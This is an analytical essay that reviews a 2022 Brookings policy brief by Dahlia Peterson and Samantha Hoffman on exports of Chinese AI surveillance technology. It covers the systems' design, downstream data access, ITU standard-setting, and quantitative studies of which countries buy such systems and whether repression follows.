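# Dahlia Peterson on the geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption

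## The 2022 brief, its authors and the technology it covers

*Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* (2022) is a policy brief by Dahlia Peterson and Samantha Hoffman, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Peterson was then a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Hoffman was a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The brief covers AI surveillance, meaning cameras, sensors, databases and software that use AI to identify, track or flag people for police or other authorities.

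Peterson and Hoffman argue mainly that democracies and authoritarian states are adopting AI surveillance technology faster than the public can debate its consequences and limits. China is central to their argument because it is "arguably the leading exporter" of complete systems, and because Chinese companies design those systems for the needs of the party-state, with few ethical obstacles. They fear that foreign buyers may adopt some of the party-state's aims along with the equipment, and they close with eight recommendations to democratic governments and civil society.

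Peterson and Hoffman claim that Chinese surveillance technology is more often designed explicitly for coercion than technology from other countries. They also list American, European, Israeli, Russian, South Korean and Japanese producers, and they say that technology from Oosto, an Israeli company that supplies checkpoints in the West Bank, also serves coercive political aims.

The brief is a synthesis of published research, journalism, company announcements and government documents, cited in 68 endnotes, and has no dataset of its own. Much of the material on ethnic profiling comes from IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, and much of the material on exports comes from ASPI's map of Chinese technology companies. Each claim is therefore only as reliable as its source, and Peterson and Hoffman warn in an endnote that global tallies of Chinese exports disagree because researchers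 define and count them differently. Steven Feldstein and Charles Rollet, two of the four people they thank for comments on drafts, also wrote works that the brief cites, so some of the checking was done by contributors to the small literature it draws on.

### What Peterson and Hoffman had written before

Peterson studied surveillance within China before she studied exports of the technology. In *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang*, Millward and Peterson (2020) described the mass surveillance and internment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples in China's north-west, and named companies that supplied it. By 2018 nearly 1,400 Chinese firms were competing for contracts in Xinjiang, and American companies such as Intel, NVIDIA, Seagate and Western Digital were selling hardware that Chinese surveillance operations used.

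A month later, Peterson (2020) turned to the national programmes in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State*, and reported that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. The paper already included some of the 2022 recommendations, such as rival technical standards for face recognition and public money for software that obscures faces. In a September 2021 article on CSET's site, Peterson discussed data fusion, which merges separate datasets so that police can search and analyse them together. Peterson criticised US policy for concentrating on face and voice recognition companies and overlooking the systems that receive their results.

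Hoffman had studied what data Chinese technology collects and who can obtain it, in a 2021 report for the National Endowment for Democracy and another, with Nathan Attrill, for ASPI. The 2022 brief cites the ASPI report to support the point that a system's user does not fully control what others do with its data.

The 2022 brief is the latest work on surveillance exports listed on CSET's page on Peterson. The work listed after June 2022 covers AI education and the AI workforce, and includes testimony on that theme to a US congressional commission in February 2023.

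### From a street camera to a police alert

Peterson and Hoffman divide the technology into four layers, a scheme they take from the Internet of Things, the engineering of everyday networked devices. A single image can show how the layers fit together. In 2019 officials in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in southern China, planned to buy 300 cameras compatible with face recognition, including some for the bus station. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, found the plan in 2020 among some 76,000 government procurement notices.

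A camera of this sort belongs to the first layer, devices. It photographs a woman as she gets off a bus, and its own processor may pick out her face from the rest of the frame. The image then travels through the second layer, data transmission. The brief's examples are WiFi and mobile networks; Xiqiao's officials planned to rent fibre-optic cable. In the third layer, cloud infrastructure, servers receive and store the streams from many cameras. Applications in the fourth layer convert the face into numbers, compare them with those for faces on a watchlist and, if one is close enough, send a police officer an alert with a name, place and time.

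Several companies may share one such chain. According to Peterson's CSET article, a local project in Fujian province combined products from Yitu, Huawei and Hikvision. The division of labour matters because, as Peterson and Hoffman stress, the use of a system depends on the aims of its operator and of anyone else who can access its data. A firm that runs the servers could see a great deal of that data, unlike one that only sells the cameras, which may see none.

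The division between the layers has changed since 2022. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a May 2026 summary of a Financial Times investigation, describes Hikvision and Huawei cameras with built-in vision and language models that do much of the analysis in the camera itself. Other Chinese agencies keep their old cameras and process the video on AI computers nearby, which cuts their cloud costs.

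### Verification, identification and facial analysis

Face recognition first turns a face into a "faceprint", a mathematical description of its features. Face verification compares one face with one record to check that a person is who they claim to be. Banks and gyms use it. Face identification compares one face with many records to find out who a person is.

Facial analysis estimates traits such as age, gender, emotion or ethnicity rather than identifying people. Peterson and Hoffman note that critics consider it fundamentally inaccurate. Schmitz (2018), in *Facial Recognition In China Is Big Business As Local Governments Boost Surveillance*, describes trying the technology at the Beijing headquarters of SenseTime, one of China's largest AI companies. The software estimated the 44-year-old reporter's age as 37 and gave an attractiveness score of 98, though an employee later whispered that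 everyone gets a high score.

One-to-many search, or identification, matters most for policing. Verification requires a person to present themselves and claim an identity, but police usually have a face without a name. Identification can work on everyone who walks past a camera, without their cooperation or knowledge. It can also be used later, on stored footage of a protest or a private visit.

The same feature multiplies mistakes. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That hardly matters at a gym door, but a street camera with a watchlist of 100,000 people makes 100,000 comparisons for each passer-by. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5 per cent, so 10,000 people who are not on the list would set off about 950 false alerts. Police can require a closer match, but then they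 miss more of the people they are looking for.

Facial analysis poses a different danger when a state wants to sort people by group. In December 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, issued face-recognition guidelines that called for the detection of Uyghurs. Peterson and Hoffman report that by 2019 police appeared to have requested more specific or advanced versions of this capability in at least 12 projects across the country. This is the brief's best evidence for its claim about design, because the political purpose is written into the technical specification. However, the evidence concerns systems inside China and doesn't show how much of that purpose remains when the technology is exported.

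### The Chinese systems behind the exports

China built its current surveillance network in stages, each building on the equipment of the one before. Skynet, which dates from 2005, is a network of video cameras in urban public places that covers main districts around the clock and smaller streets part of the time. By 2018 it reportedly had 20 million cameras. A slightly older programme, Safe Cities, linked police cameras with traffic management and disaster warnings, and shares its name with the command-centre platforms that Huawei sells abroad. Peterson cautions that the boundaries between these programmes are often unclear, and that nobody outside the state has a reliable count of the cameras that can recognise faces.

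Nine government and party bodies launched Sharp Eyes in 2015 to extend Skynet into the countryside and connect public cameras with private ones. They aimed to cover all "key public spaces" by 2020. Sharp Eyes gathers phone numbers, device addresses and WeChat accounts as well as pictures. It also relies heavily on people. In Linyi, the pilot city, residents could watch surveillance feeds on their televisions and report a crime with the remote control.

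Police Cloud, from the same year, is mainly a data-fusion system. Provincial computing centres combine camera footage with medical histories, hotel stays, deliveries, supermarket memberships, social media names and records of petitions to the government. The police use it to trace a person's movements and find relationships an officer would miss, and they hope to predict unrest. They give special attention to seven categories of "focus personnel", including petitioners and people "undermining social stability", a category that could include almost any critic.

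The most intrusive of these systems is Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by a subsidiary of the state-owned defence group CETC. It links a person's identity card to their face, blood type and height, and tracks their phone and car. Checkpoints called "data doors" look like airport metal detectors but also recognise faces, check identity cards and read identifying numbers from phones. The platform flags lawful behaviour as suspicious, such as using WhatsApp, driving someone else's car or consuming "too much" electricity. It then alerts an officer, who can stop the person for questioning.

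In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,421 people in four areas of southern Xinjiang. Authorities sent 15,683 of them (nearly two-thirds) to internment camps, arrested 706 (fewer than 3 per cent) as criminals and placed 2,096 under "preventive surveillance". Millward and Peterson take these figures from classified Chinese government bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained. The figures show that the platform was more than a filing system, but not how much officers decided for themselves between the alert and the camp.

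Xinjiang is not representative of surveillance across China. The region has faced the harshest methods, and police elsewhere have treated them as a model, but Peterson points out that neither Skynet nor Sharp Eyes began there.

### The limits in 2020, and how far they still hold

Chinese state media once claimed that Skynet could scan the entire population in a second with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Peterson contrasted this claim with a remark by a vice-president of Megvii, a leading Chinese face-recognition company, who said in 2018 that the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. Megvii's vice-president Xie Yinan had told Schmitz a few months earlier that even the fastest servers could not cope with thousands of cameras and hundreds of millions of people. Xie added that Chinese cameras stood 2.8 metres above the ground,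 too high to capture faces.

These remarks deserve some suspicion. Both came from Megvii's management, speaking to foreign reporters, and a company that sells to the police has reason to make its product sound harmless. The claim about camera height is hard to reconcile with Megvii's own business, or with the account of an activist in the same story, who said that police had used face recognition to identify a visitor to his home.

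The state's own procurement notices give better evidence of the limits. ChinaFile concluded from a sample of them that Chinese surveillance was still an "unfinished patchwork". When Chongxin county, in the north-west, sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, its notice listed only five as compatible with face recognition. But purchases were rising fast. In ChinaFile's sample, one contract award mentioned the "human face" in 2009, and about 470 did in 2019. The notices show what officials wanted and bought, but little about how well any of it worked.

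The data posed a harder problem. Records were incomplete or unreliable, databases were incompatible, and each department kept the video it collected. Chinese officials call the result "information islands". Data moved more easily between levels of a ministry than from one ministry to another, and officials who could have merged it were sometimes wary of the risk. According to Peterson's CSET article, Beijing's authorities were still looking in 2019 for a platform to pool footage from about 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments.

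The 2022 brief includes little of this. Its section on constraints deals with law and politics, and the technical difficulties it mentions are bad lighting and face masks. A reader unfamiliar with Peterson's earlier work could easily imagine a more complete Chinese system than the one that work describes.

By 2026 that picture was more accurate. According to The Decoder, officers with the latest Hikvision equipment can type a description, such as a woman in a red hat, and receive matching clips. Processing footage in or near the camera also eases the bottleneck Megvii's executives described, because central servers no longer have to analyse every frame. The upgrades have been selective so far, and early installations are in dense urban areas and around military and government buildings.

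Data fusion has advanced too. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes an unsecured police dashboard that a researcher using the pseudonym NetAskari found online. The dashboard was for Zhangjiakou, a host city of the 2022 Winter Olympics. It recorded the train carriage and seat in which a person arrived, collected photographs from face-recognition gates at ski resorts, and graphed who met whom on camera. It could also alert police when a foreign journalist they had tagged entered their area. The dashboard was a demonstration version filled with real records, so it is good evidence of what data the designers could combine, but weaker evidence of how officers use it day to day.

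The same kind of system now reaches well beyond Xinjiang. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research group C4ADS, finds a common surveillance architecture in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that the study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, about four times ChinaFile's total. Some systems are still isolated, however. NetAskari, in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, uses a Chinese police handbook to explain the shared protocols and database designs that underlie Sharp Eyes, and describes a gradual integration that is still under way.

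## How surveillance exports could spread authoritarian practice

Peterson and Hoffman give four reasons to fear that Chinese political aims will spread with Chinese equipment. They don't clearly separate these reasons, and the evidence for them is very uneven. A product's design may serve a political purpose. A cheap, complete system may give a police force powers it could not have built itself. Footage and records may reach the supplier, and through it the Chinese state. Chinese companies may also write technical standards that other countries then follow.

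### Design

The argument about design is that police specify a function, which a company builds and then sells abroad.

Official standards in China determine what public tenders specify, and therefore what a company must offer to win a contract. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal in London, describes the December 2017 guidelines on Uyghur detection as a draft that the ministry never published, although Peterson and Hoffman describe them as "released". A similar standard published in 2017 lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" among the attributes that a face-recognition system should detect, without naming any group. Such features are officially "recommended", but a supplier of the standards advised treating them as mandatory.

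Healy takes "ethnicity" to be shorthand for "Uyghur", and the tenders partly support this reading. IPVM, where Healy works, found the 12 projects that the brief mentions. They date from January 2018 to October 2019 and range from Gansu province to a district of Beijing. Most of the buyers were police, but one was a court in the southern city of Yulin, which wanted software that could label a face "Uyghur" or "Han". IPVM thinks there were almost certainly more projects, since tender documents don't stay online for long. The draft guidelines required software to be only 70 per cent accurate.

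Companies built what the police wanted, and some helped write the requirements. Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, described one of its police systems as giving "real-time Uyghur warnings". Its smaller rival Uniview co-authored two of the police standards that call for tracking ethnicity or skin colour, according to IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation*, which corrected an earlier count of six. In a reply that appears in Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards* (2021), Dahua denied only having a part in the section of one standard that mentions ethnic groups.

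Demand for software that detects ethnicity continued after the brief was published. Hikvision said in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting cameras with software that identifies minorities. According to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023), a county in Hainan awarded a $6 million contract five months later that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection. IPVM's *Shanghai launches new Uyghur Ethnicity detection* describes the same function at 14 police stations in central Shanghai, as part of an expansion that began in late 2023.

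It is much less clear whether any of this spreads abroad. Healy points out that ethnicity detection is a separate technology from face recognition, although companies often market it as an extension. A company can therefore export a working face-recognition system without it. To build a Uyghur detector, engineers need thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work. A foreign government that wanted to single out a minority of its own would have little use for that detector and would need someone to train a new one.

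The closest thing to evidence of transfer is an IPVM report, relayed in NDTV's *Cameras With "Skin Colour Analytics" In China Triggers Rights Concern* (2023), that Dahua was selling cameras with "skin colour analytics" in Europe. In The Standard's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'*, Dahua denies that it designs products for racial identification. Skin colour is one of the attributes in the Chinese police standards, so at least one function from those standards was on sale outside China. But police can also use it to look for a suspect whom a witness has described. It is also different from Uyghur detection, and neither Healy nor the brief identifies a foreign police force that received that capability.

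### Capacity

A Chinese surveillance system can make repression easier even if the buyer shares none of China's political aims. Suppose a city's police want to search all their cameras at once but have no engineers to connect cameras, storage, maps and databases. A supplier sells them all of these as one working system, at a price the city can afford. The police can then follow a person across the city and decide for themselves how to use that ability.

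The supply of surveillance technology is well documented. Dahua's *Government Solution Guide 2025* (2025), an English-language catalogue, covers city security, traffic management, transport and environmental protection. The company spent 4.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, about 13 per cent of its revenue. No municipal police force could match that spending, but it can buy the resulting products. Peterson and Hoffman add that Chinese companies have offered equipment and software in Latin America at a discount or for free, which prepared the market for later sales. A cheap first purchase can be hard to undo, because switching is expensive once officers have learned one supplier's software and stored their records in it. The supplier may then add new functions through upgrades that nobody debates.

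It is harder to show that the buyer could not have got a similar system elsewhere. Peterson and Hoffman name producers in several other countries. If one of those would have sold a similar system at a similar price, the Chinese export changed little beyond who supplied the cameras. Chinese suppliers probably make the most difference through price, because a discount matters most to governments that would otherwise have gone without. The brief includes no comparison of bids that would test this.

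A sale also shows only that a government has gained the capacity for repression. Showing that repression took place requires evidence of how the government used the system, because police can use the same search to find a dissident or a stolen car. Peterson and Hoffman accept that these systems improve ordinary police work.

### Data

Peterson and Hoffman's third concern is what they call downstream data access: a system's supplier, or someone else along the supply chain, may be able to obtain the data it generates. This concern applies even to buyers with no interest in repression. Their example is Uniview, which has installed more than 4,000 cameras at cash machines belonging to Bank Rakyat Indonesia, one of Indonesia's largest banks.

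Uniview describes the installation on a page of its website titled *Easy Series*. Each site has one camera and one recorder. About 750 of the cameras can turn and zoom, and more than 3,000 are simpler models. Uniview advertises body detection, intrusion detection and automatic backup, and says the equipment can connect to the bank's own monitoring system. The page doesn't mention face recognition or any access to the footage by Uniview.

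These cameras could serve the Chinese state only if, among other things, their footage left the bank. Each site has a recorder, so the footage is first stored on a disk in Indonesia. Uniview's engineers might get access to it through remote maintenance, a cloud service or a software flaw, or the bank might send them clips when something goes wrong. All of these are technically ordinary, but there is no evidence of any of them here.

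Uniview would then have to use the footage to improve its software. Cash machines are a promising source of faces because customers stand still at close range. Engineers could extract the faces, group the pictures that show the same person and train a recognition system on them. Faces from abroad can be especially useful if a company's existing data lack variety. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, a summary of a 2019 Financial Times investigation, notes that African data could help Chinese companies match darker-skinned faces more accurately. The last step, from better software to Chinese policing, is the most plausible, because Uniview would have a ready market at home, where it claimed in 2020 to have won 741 "Safe City" projects and 249 Sharp Eyes projects.

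Chinese authorities could also demand the footage itself. Peterson and Hoffman list four laws passed between 2015 and 2021, whose protections they call arguably too weak. One of them, the National Intelligence Law, requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work (Article 7). Another, the Data Security Law, requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime (Article 35). Peterson and Hoffman acknowledge that many countries have laws that let the police obtain company data, including data from overseas, but argue that China's are more dangerous because "national security" can mean almost anything there.

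Whatever its legal duty, Uniview cannot hand over footage from Jakarta if it holds none and cannot reach the recorders, unless the authorities also order it to build remote access. How the bank has configured its network therefore matters at least as much as Chinese law.

Peterson and Hoffman are less careful than this. Soon after the cash machine example, they write that the data "help not only the end user but also the company" that supplies the technology, as though this were already happening. They show that the company could receive data this way, but not that it has received any Indonesian customer's facial data.

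### Standards

The argument about standards concerns the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body that sets technical standards for communications. Citing leaked documents, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for face recognition and video monitoring. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) gives a commercial motive, which is that makers of Chinese products get a head start if a standard reflects how those products already work.

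Critics objected that the draft on face recognition went beyond engineering. It required race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars to be stored in a database, and it recommended uses for the technology. ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), a submission by a Washington technology think tank, lists these uses: police examining people in public places, employers checking attendance, and police comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". Peterson and Hoffman took the last item to mean face recognition in local libraries, but both "libraries" in ITIF's wording are plainly databases. The proposal was therefore to check a whole local population against a list of wanted people, which is considerably worse than using face recognition in libraries.

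An ITU standard begins as a written proposal from a member. *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), explains that companies can join and help write drafts, but only states can vote. If a study group accepts the proposal, editors develop the text, and the whole process typically takes about two years. Approval then follows one of two procedures. The faster one lets a text pass after a few weeks of comment if nobody raises a serious objection. The ITU uses the traditional one, which involves a formal consultation of governments, for texts that may affect policy or regulation. The public cannot read the drafts at any stage, and human rights specialists rarely attend the meetings.

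Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights online, told the Financial Times that African states "tend to go along with" what China and the ITU put forward. Western companies have less reason to attend ITU meetings because they do most of their standards work in other bodies.

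ITIF thinks the danger is easy to exaggerate. ITU standards are voluntary, and if the United States and Britain refused to recognise one, companies would have little reason to follow it. This argument is convincing for companies that sell mainly to rich countries, but weaker for a Chinese supplier whose customers are in Africa and Asia, particularly if their governments write the standard into tenders or law. Even then, a standard that describes how to search for fugitives does not make a government do it, and Peterson and Hoffman offer no case in which a country changed its policing because of an ITU text.

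Peterson and Hoffman's account of the face-recognition draft was also out of date. China Telecom proposed the work in September 2017. ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), the work-programme entry for what appears to be the same draft, records that the draft moved to the traditional procedure in March 2020 and that members agreed to stop work in April 2021. The entry gives no reason. In June 2022 Peterson and Hoffman still described Chinese face-recognition standards as "fast-tracked for adoption" and "widely adopted" across Africa, Asia and the Middle East. For the adoption claim they cite the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, which says that developing nations more often adopt ITU standards in general as policy. The article dates from December 2019, when the face-recognition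 standard was still a draft, so no country could have adopted it.

They also call Chinese companies the "lone proposers" of such standards. This may well have been true at the ITU, since the press reports name no others, but that doesn't mean buyers had no alternative. By 2019, ISO and the IEC, two other standards bodies, had a joint standard on biometrics in video surveillance. A catalogue entry for it, iTeh Standards' *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*, lists guidance on choosing and placing cameras and on compiling watchlists, mainly for face recognition. A 2024 edition covers much the same topics. World Trade Organization rules treat ISO, the IEC and the ITU alike as international standard-setters, so a government could cite the joint standard with as much authority as an ITU one. However, the joint standard explains how to build such systems well and gives little democratic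 guidance on when to use them.

The ITU has continued to standardise surveillance. *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (ITU, 2019) summarises a May 2019 text covering video retrieval, event detection and "status prediction". A general standard for video surveillance followed that November. In November 2023 a working party put forward an architecture for big data in video surveillance under the faster procedure (ITU, 2023). A standard on recognising vehicles is still in preparation. Face recognition does not appear in the study group's 2022–2024 list of work under the traditional procedure (ITU, 2025), though that list excludes work under the faster procedure. Chinese companies may therefore have gained more from these more routine texts on video systems than from the face-recognition draft that caused the alarm.

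### Are Chinese exports more dangerous than others?

Peterson and Hoffman say that surveillance technology from authoritarian countries, "namely China", poses greater risks than other exports, but they also supply the best evidence against this claim. Libyan security agents under Muammar Gaddafi used technology from the French company Amesys to spy on journalists' communications. Bahraini authorities probably used technology from the German company Trovicor to intercept the emails and text messages of activists they detained and abused. The Israeli companies NSO Group, Candiru, Cognyte and Paragon sell governments tools that can break into a device without any action by its owner. Oosto's equipment at West Bank checkpoints is another counterexample.

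They reply that Chinese systems are "often explicitly designed for coercive purposes", and that companies such as Huawei and Hikvision sell to governments with poor human rights records. The point about customers doesn't distinguish China from other exporters, who sold to such governments in Libya and Bahrain. The point about design is stronger, but it proves less than they want, because software that silently takes over a phone is as coercive in design as anything in a Safe City platform. Its makers can answer that police may use it lawfully against criminals, but so can makers of face-recognition cameras.

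Uyghur detection, by contrast, sorts people by ethnicity, whatever they have done, and it is difficult to think of a legitimate police use for it. The claim of greater risk would be strong if Chinese companies routinely exported functions like that, but their documented exports are mostly general equipment for finding and following people. The hardware is not purely Chinese either. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from 2024 and 2025 on data centre projects in Xinjiang.

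The harms are also hard to compare. Spyware reveals more about each person than a city's cameras do, but it is used on far fewer people. Peterson and Hoffman offer no common measure, such as how often buyers abuse systems from each country, so their ranking is a judgement. The strongest reason to single out China is probably the state's power over its companies, which could give Beijing access to data that the buyer never meant to share. However, Peterson and Hoffman have the least evidence of that power actually being used.

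A surveillance system's design matters even when the buyer decides how to use it, because officials can use any installed function once they have permission, without buying anything extra. According to the brief, Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 face-recognition cameras in 2017, but the authorities left some features unused because French law bans real-time face recognition. The brief also cites Myanmar, where the capital has 335 Huawei cameras and the military junta removed the legal protections against warrantless surveillance.

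## What the evidence from adopting countries shows

Judging whether surveillance exports spread repression requires knowing which governments buy the technology, why they buy it, and what changes afterwards. A good list of sales can be enough to identify the buyers. Their motives are harder to establish, and estimating the effect of a purchase also requires estimating how the government would have behaved without it.

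Peterson and Hoffman rely mostly on individual cases. The contrast between Valenciennes and Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, suggests that legal limits matter more than equipment, but neither case shows what the cameras changed. The cameras in Naypyidaw alert the authorities to people on a wanted list, using recognition software that Huawei says it did not develop. To show that the cameras made the junta more repressive, one would need to know whom the police caught with them and whether informers and checkpoints would have caught the same people anyway.

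The evidence from Ecuador's emergency and surveillance system, ECU 911, is just as ambiguous. The Chinese state-owned company CEIEC built it with Huawei equipment. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, notes that companies advertise Ecuador as a success in cutting crime, while critics cite it as a case of political surveillance. Both claims could be true. By 2020, Serbia's interior ministry and watchdog groups were in dispute over Huawei's Safe City project in Belgrade. The groups doubted that video surveillance on this scale was compatible with the country's data protection law. Malta's government faced similar objections to a Huawei project. The project's director replied that the data would stay in Malta and that Huawei would have no direct access to it, even for technical support.

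The most detailed account of abuse comes from Uganda. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 political science article, Carter and Carter retell press reports about Bobi Wine, a musician who became a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. In 2018 Ugandan police put spyware on Wine's phone, and Huawei engineers who shared an office with them helped them read encrypted messages and track his movements. Huawei staff gave similar help against journalists in Zambia, which had an elected government. The Ugandan government clearly wanted to spy before the engineers helped, since a 2010 law already let it monitor private communications, but its police lacked the skills the engineers provided. Both cases involved phones, not street cameras.

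### Who buys

By 2020, researchers had published very different counts of the countries with Chinese surveillance technology. Freedom House counted 18 in 2018, ASPI 43 in April 2019, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies 52 that autumn. The Carnegie Endowment's figure was more than 60, according to the Japan Times (2019). Huawei claimed in its annual report for 2018 that its Safe City systems alone were in more than 100 countries and regions. Greitens, a political scientist, searched company, government and press reports in four languages and counted at least 80 countries since 2008, the figure Peterson also gave in 2020.

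Definitions explain some of the disagreement. Greitens counts only platforms that combine data for a police command centre, so a city that only bought Hikvision cameras does not qualify. Even with this stricter definition, Greitens's total is higher than any other researcher's, which suggests that the others missed many projects. Huawei has a commercial reason to exaggerate. Peterson and Hoffman use ASPI's later count of over 100 places with Huawei's smart-city and safe-city technology, but one country may have several of these places.

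In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, first released in 2023 and revised in April 2025, the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues count deals instead of countries. They used software to extract the seller, buyer and year from each of the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of Carnegie's report, and research assistants confirmed that 313 of the sources described real deals. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, and later those of 2,878 surveillance companies listed in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals in total from 2008 to 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of these (15 per cent) and American companies 215 (13 per cent).

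The dataset covers more than face recognition, although the paper describes it as a face recognition dataset. It includes sales to private companies, and its examples include a German security system for a bridge and Israeli software that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. It relies on announcements, so it misses secret deals.

China is a large exporter in general, so a raw count of its surveillance deals is weak evidence of a particular advantage in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods linked to other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was about as likely as other exporters to sell those goods to a given country. In surveillance AI, China's advantage over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger. The United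 States came second, more than 10 points behind. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because the AI figures come from announcements and the others from official trade statistics.

The paper gives the average number of deals per importing country for the 100 largest economies. The percentages here are each supplier's share of the row's total.

| Importing countries | All suppliers | China | United States |
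|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 (26%) | 0.8 (9%) |
| 48 strong democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 (9%) | 2.4 (13%) |

These shares are approximate. The averages imply about 190 Chinese deals with the 100 countries, whereas the paper's text reports 238.

Strong democracies, which tend to be richer, made more than twice as many deals as autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import surveillance AI, but they mean relative to these countries' purchases of other frontier technology, and even then the difference is only two to three percentage points. The difference is much larger for China's exports. Compared with its sales of other frontier goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American exports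 showed no such difference.

Other researchers find little or no connection between regime type and the adoption of Chinese technology. Greitens found only a weak correlation between how democratic a country is and whether it adopts a platform. Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. After accounting for population, income and similar factors, they found that regime type did not predict which countries received the projects. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Greitens looks at whether a country has any platform at all, and the projects Carter and Carter studied are mostly telecommunications networks, which almost every government wants.

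Democracies received about 55 per cent of Huawei's transfers by value, but if Indonesia, the largest recipient, is excluded, autocracies received nearly 70 per cent. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the same research, adds that Freedom House rates only one of the top 20 recipients, Costa Rica, as "Free".

### Why they buy

Greitens found in 2020 that countries were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms if they were strategically important to China or had high crime rates. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) told a US congressional commission that the strongest predictor was a country's strategic partnership with China, a result from a working paper with Edward Goldring. This fits the view that Beijing uses the technology to pursue its foreign policy, but a partnership may also simply bring more Chinese loans and salespeople.

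Some governments mainly want to stay in power. When Xi Jinping visited Vietnam in December 2023, the two countries agreed to cooperate to protect "regime security", including against "colour revolutions", their term for popular uprisings they blame on foreign influence. According to Greitens, other governments genuinely want to reduce violent crime, and China is often the partner that can help quickly and cheaply.

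A surveillance deal can serve both China's purposes and the buyer's. During Xi's visit to the Philippines in 2018, officials signed an agreement for a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company. They aimed to cut crime by 15 per cent and improve response times by 25 per cent. China's Eximbank agreed to lend 19.1 billion pesos of the system's 20.3 billion peso cost (about $400 million). Philippine legislators objected that Chinese law could oblige Huawei to hand over data, and the interior secretary answered that Filipinos would manage all of it.

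Credit also affects purchases of surveillance technology in Africa. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, reports on a 2026 study of 11 African countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute. Of these countries, Nigeria had spent the most on Chinese surveillance technology, over $470 million. The Chinese loans behind such projects required the borrower to buy Chinese technology and services. A government short of money may therefore choose the supplier that comes with a loan, whatever it thinks of China's political system. The statistical evidence is mixed. Carter and Carter found that countries with more Chinese aid were more likely to receive Huawei projects, but Beraja and colleagues found no such link for surveillance AI.

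The best evidence of a political motive comes from Beraja and colleagues, who tested whether autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to make Chinese surveillance deals in years of unrest. They measured unrest with a database of events in world news, which includes protests and violence but also milder events such as demands and expressions of disapproval. They compared each country with itself in other years, after removing worldwide trends. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of such a deal in the same year was 7.3 to 9.7 percentage points higher, depending on what they controlled for. For smart-city deals alone, the increase was 4.0 to 5.6 points.

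That is a substantial increase for countries that averaged about one Chinese deal every six years, but it is uncertain because the main estimates are only about twice their standard errors. It is more convincing because Beraja and colleagues found no similar increase in strong democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI or other Chinese frontier technology. A general boom in trade or news coverage is therefore an unlikely explanation.

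The increase appears only in the year of the unrest and not in the two years after it, though, which is a little odd because governments usually need months to arrange a large contract. Some may have rushed through purchases they had already planned. Because the data are annual, some deals may also have come before the unrest in the same year.

### Whether repression follows

Beraja and colleagues also studied elections in 46 weak democracies and autocracies, using an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors. Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the index between the mid-2000s and about 2020. One standard deviation more of these imports was associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 points, a large change given that the index has a standard deviation of 0.6 among such countries.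 They found no such decline in mature democracies.

This doesn't show that the technology damaged the elections. A president who fears losing office might ban a rival, jail some journalists and order a thousand cameras. Elections would then get worse and imports would rise, even if nobody installed the cameras. Beraja and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter political control.

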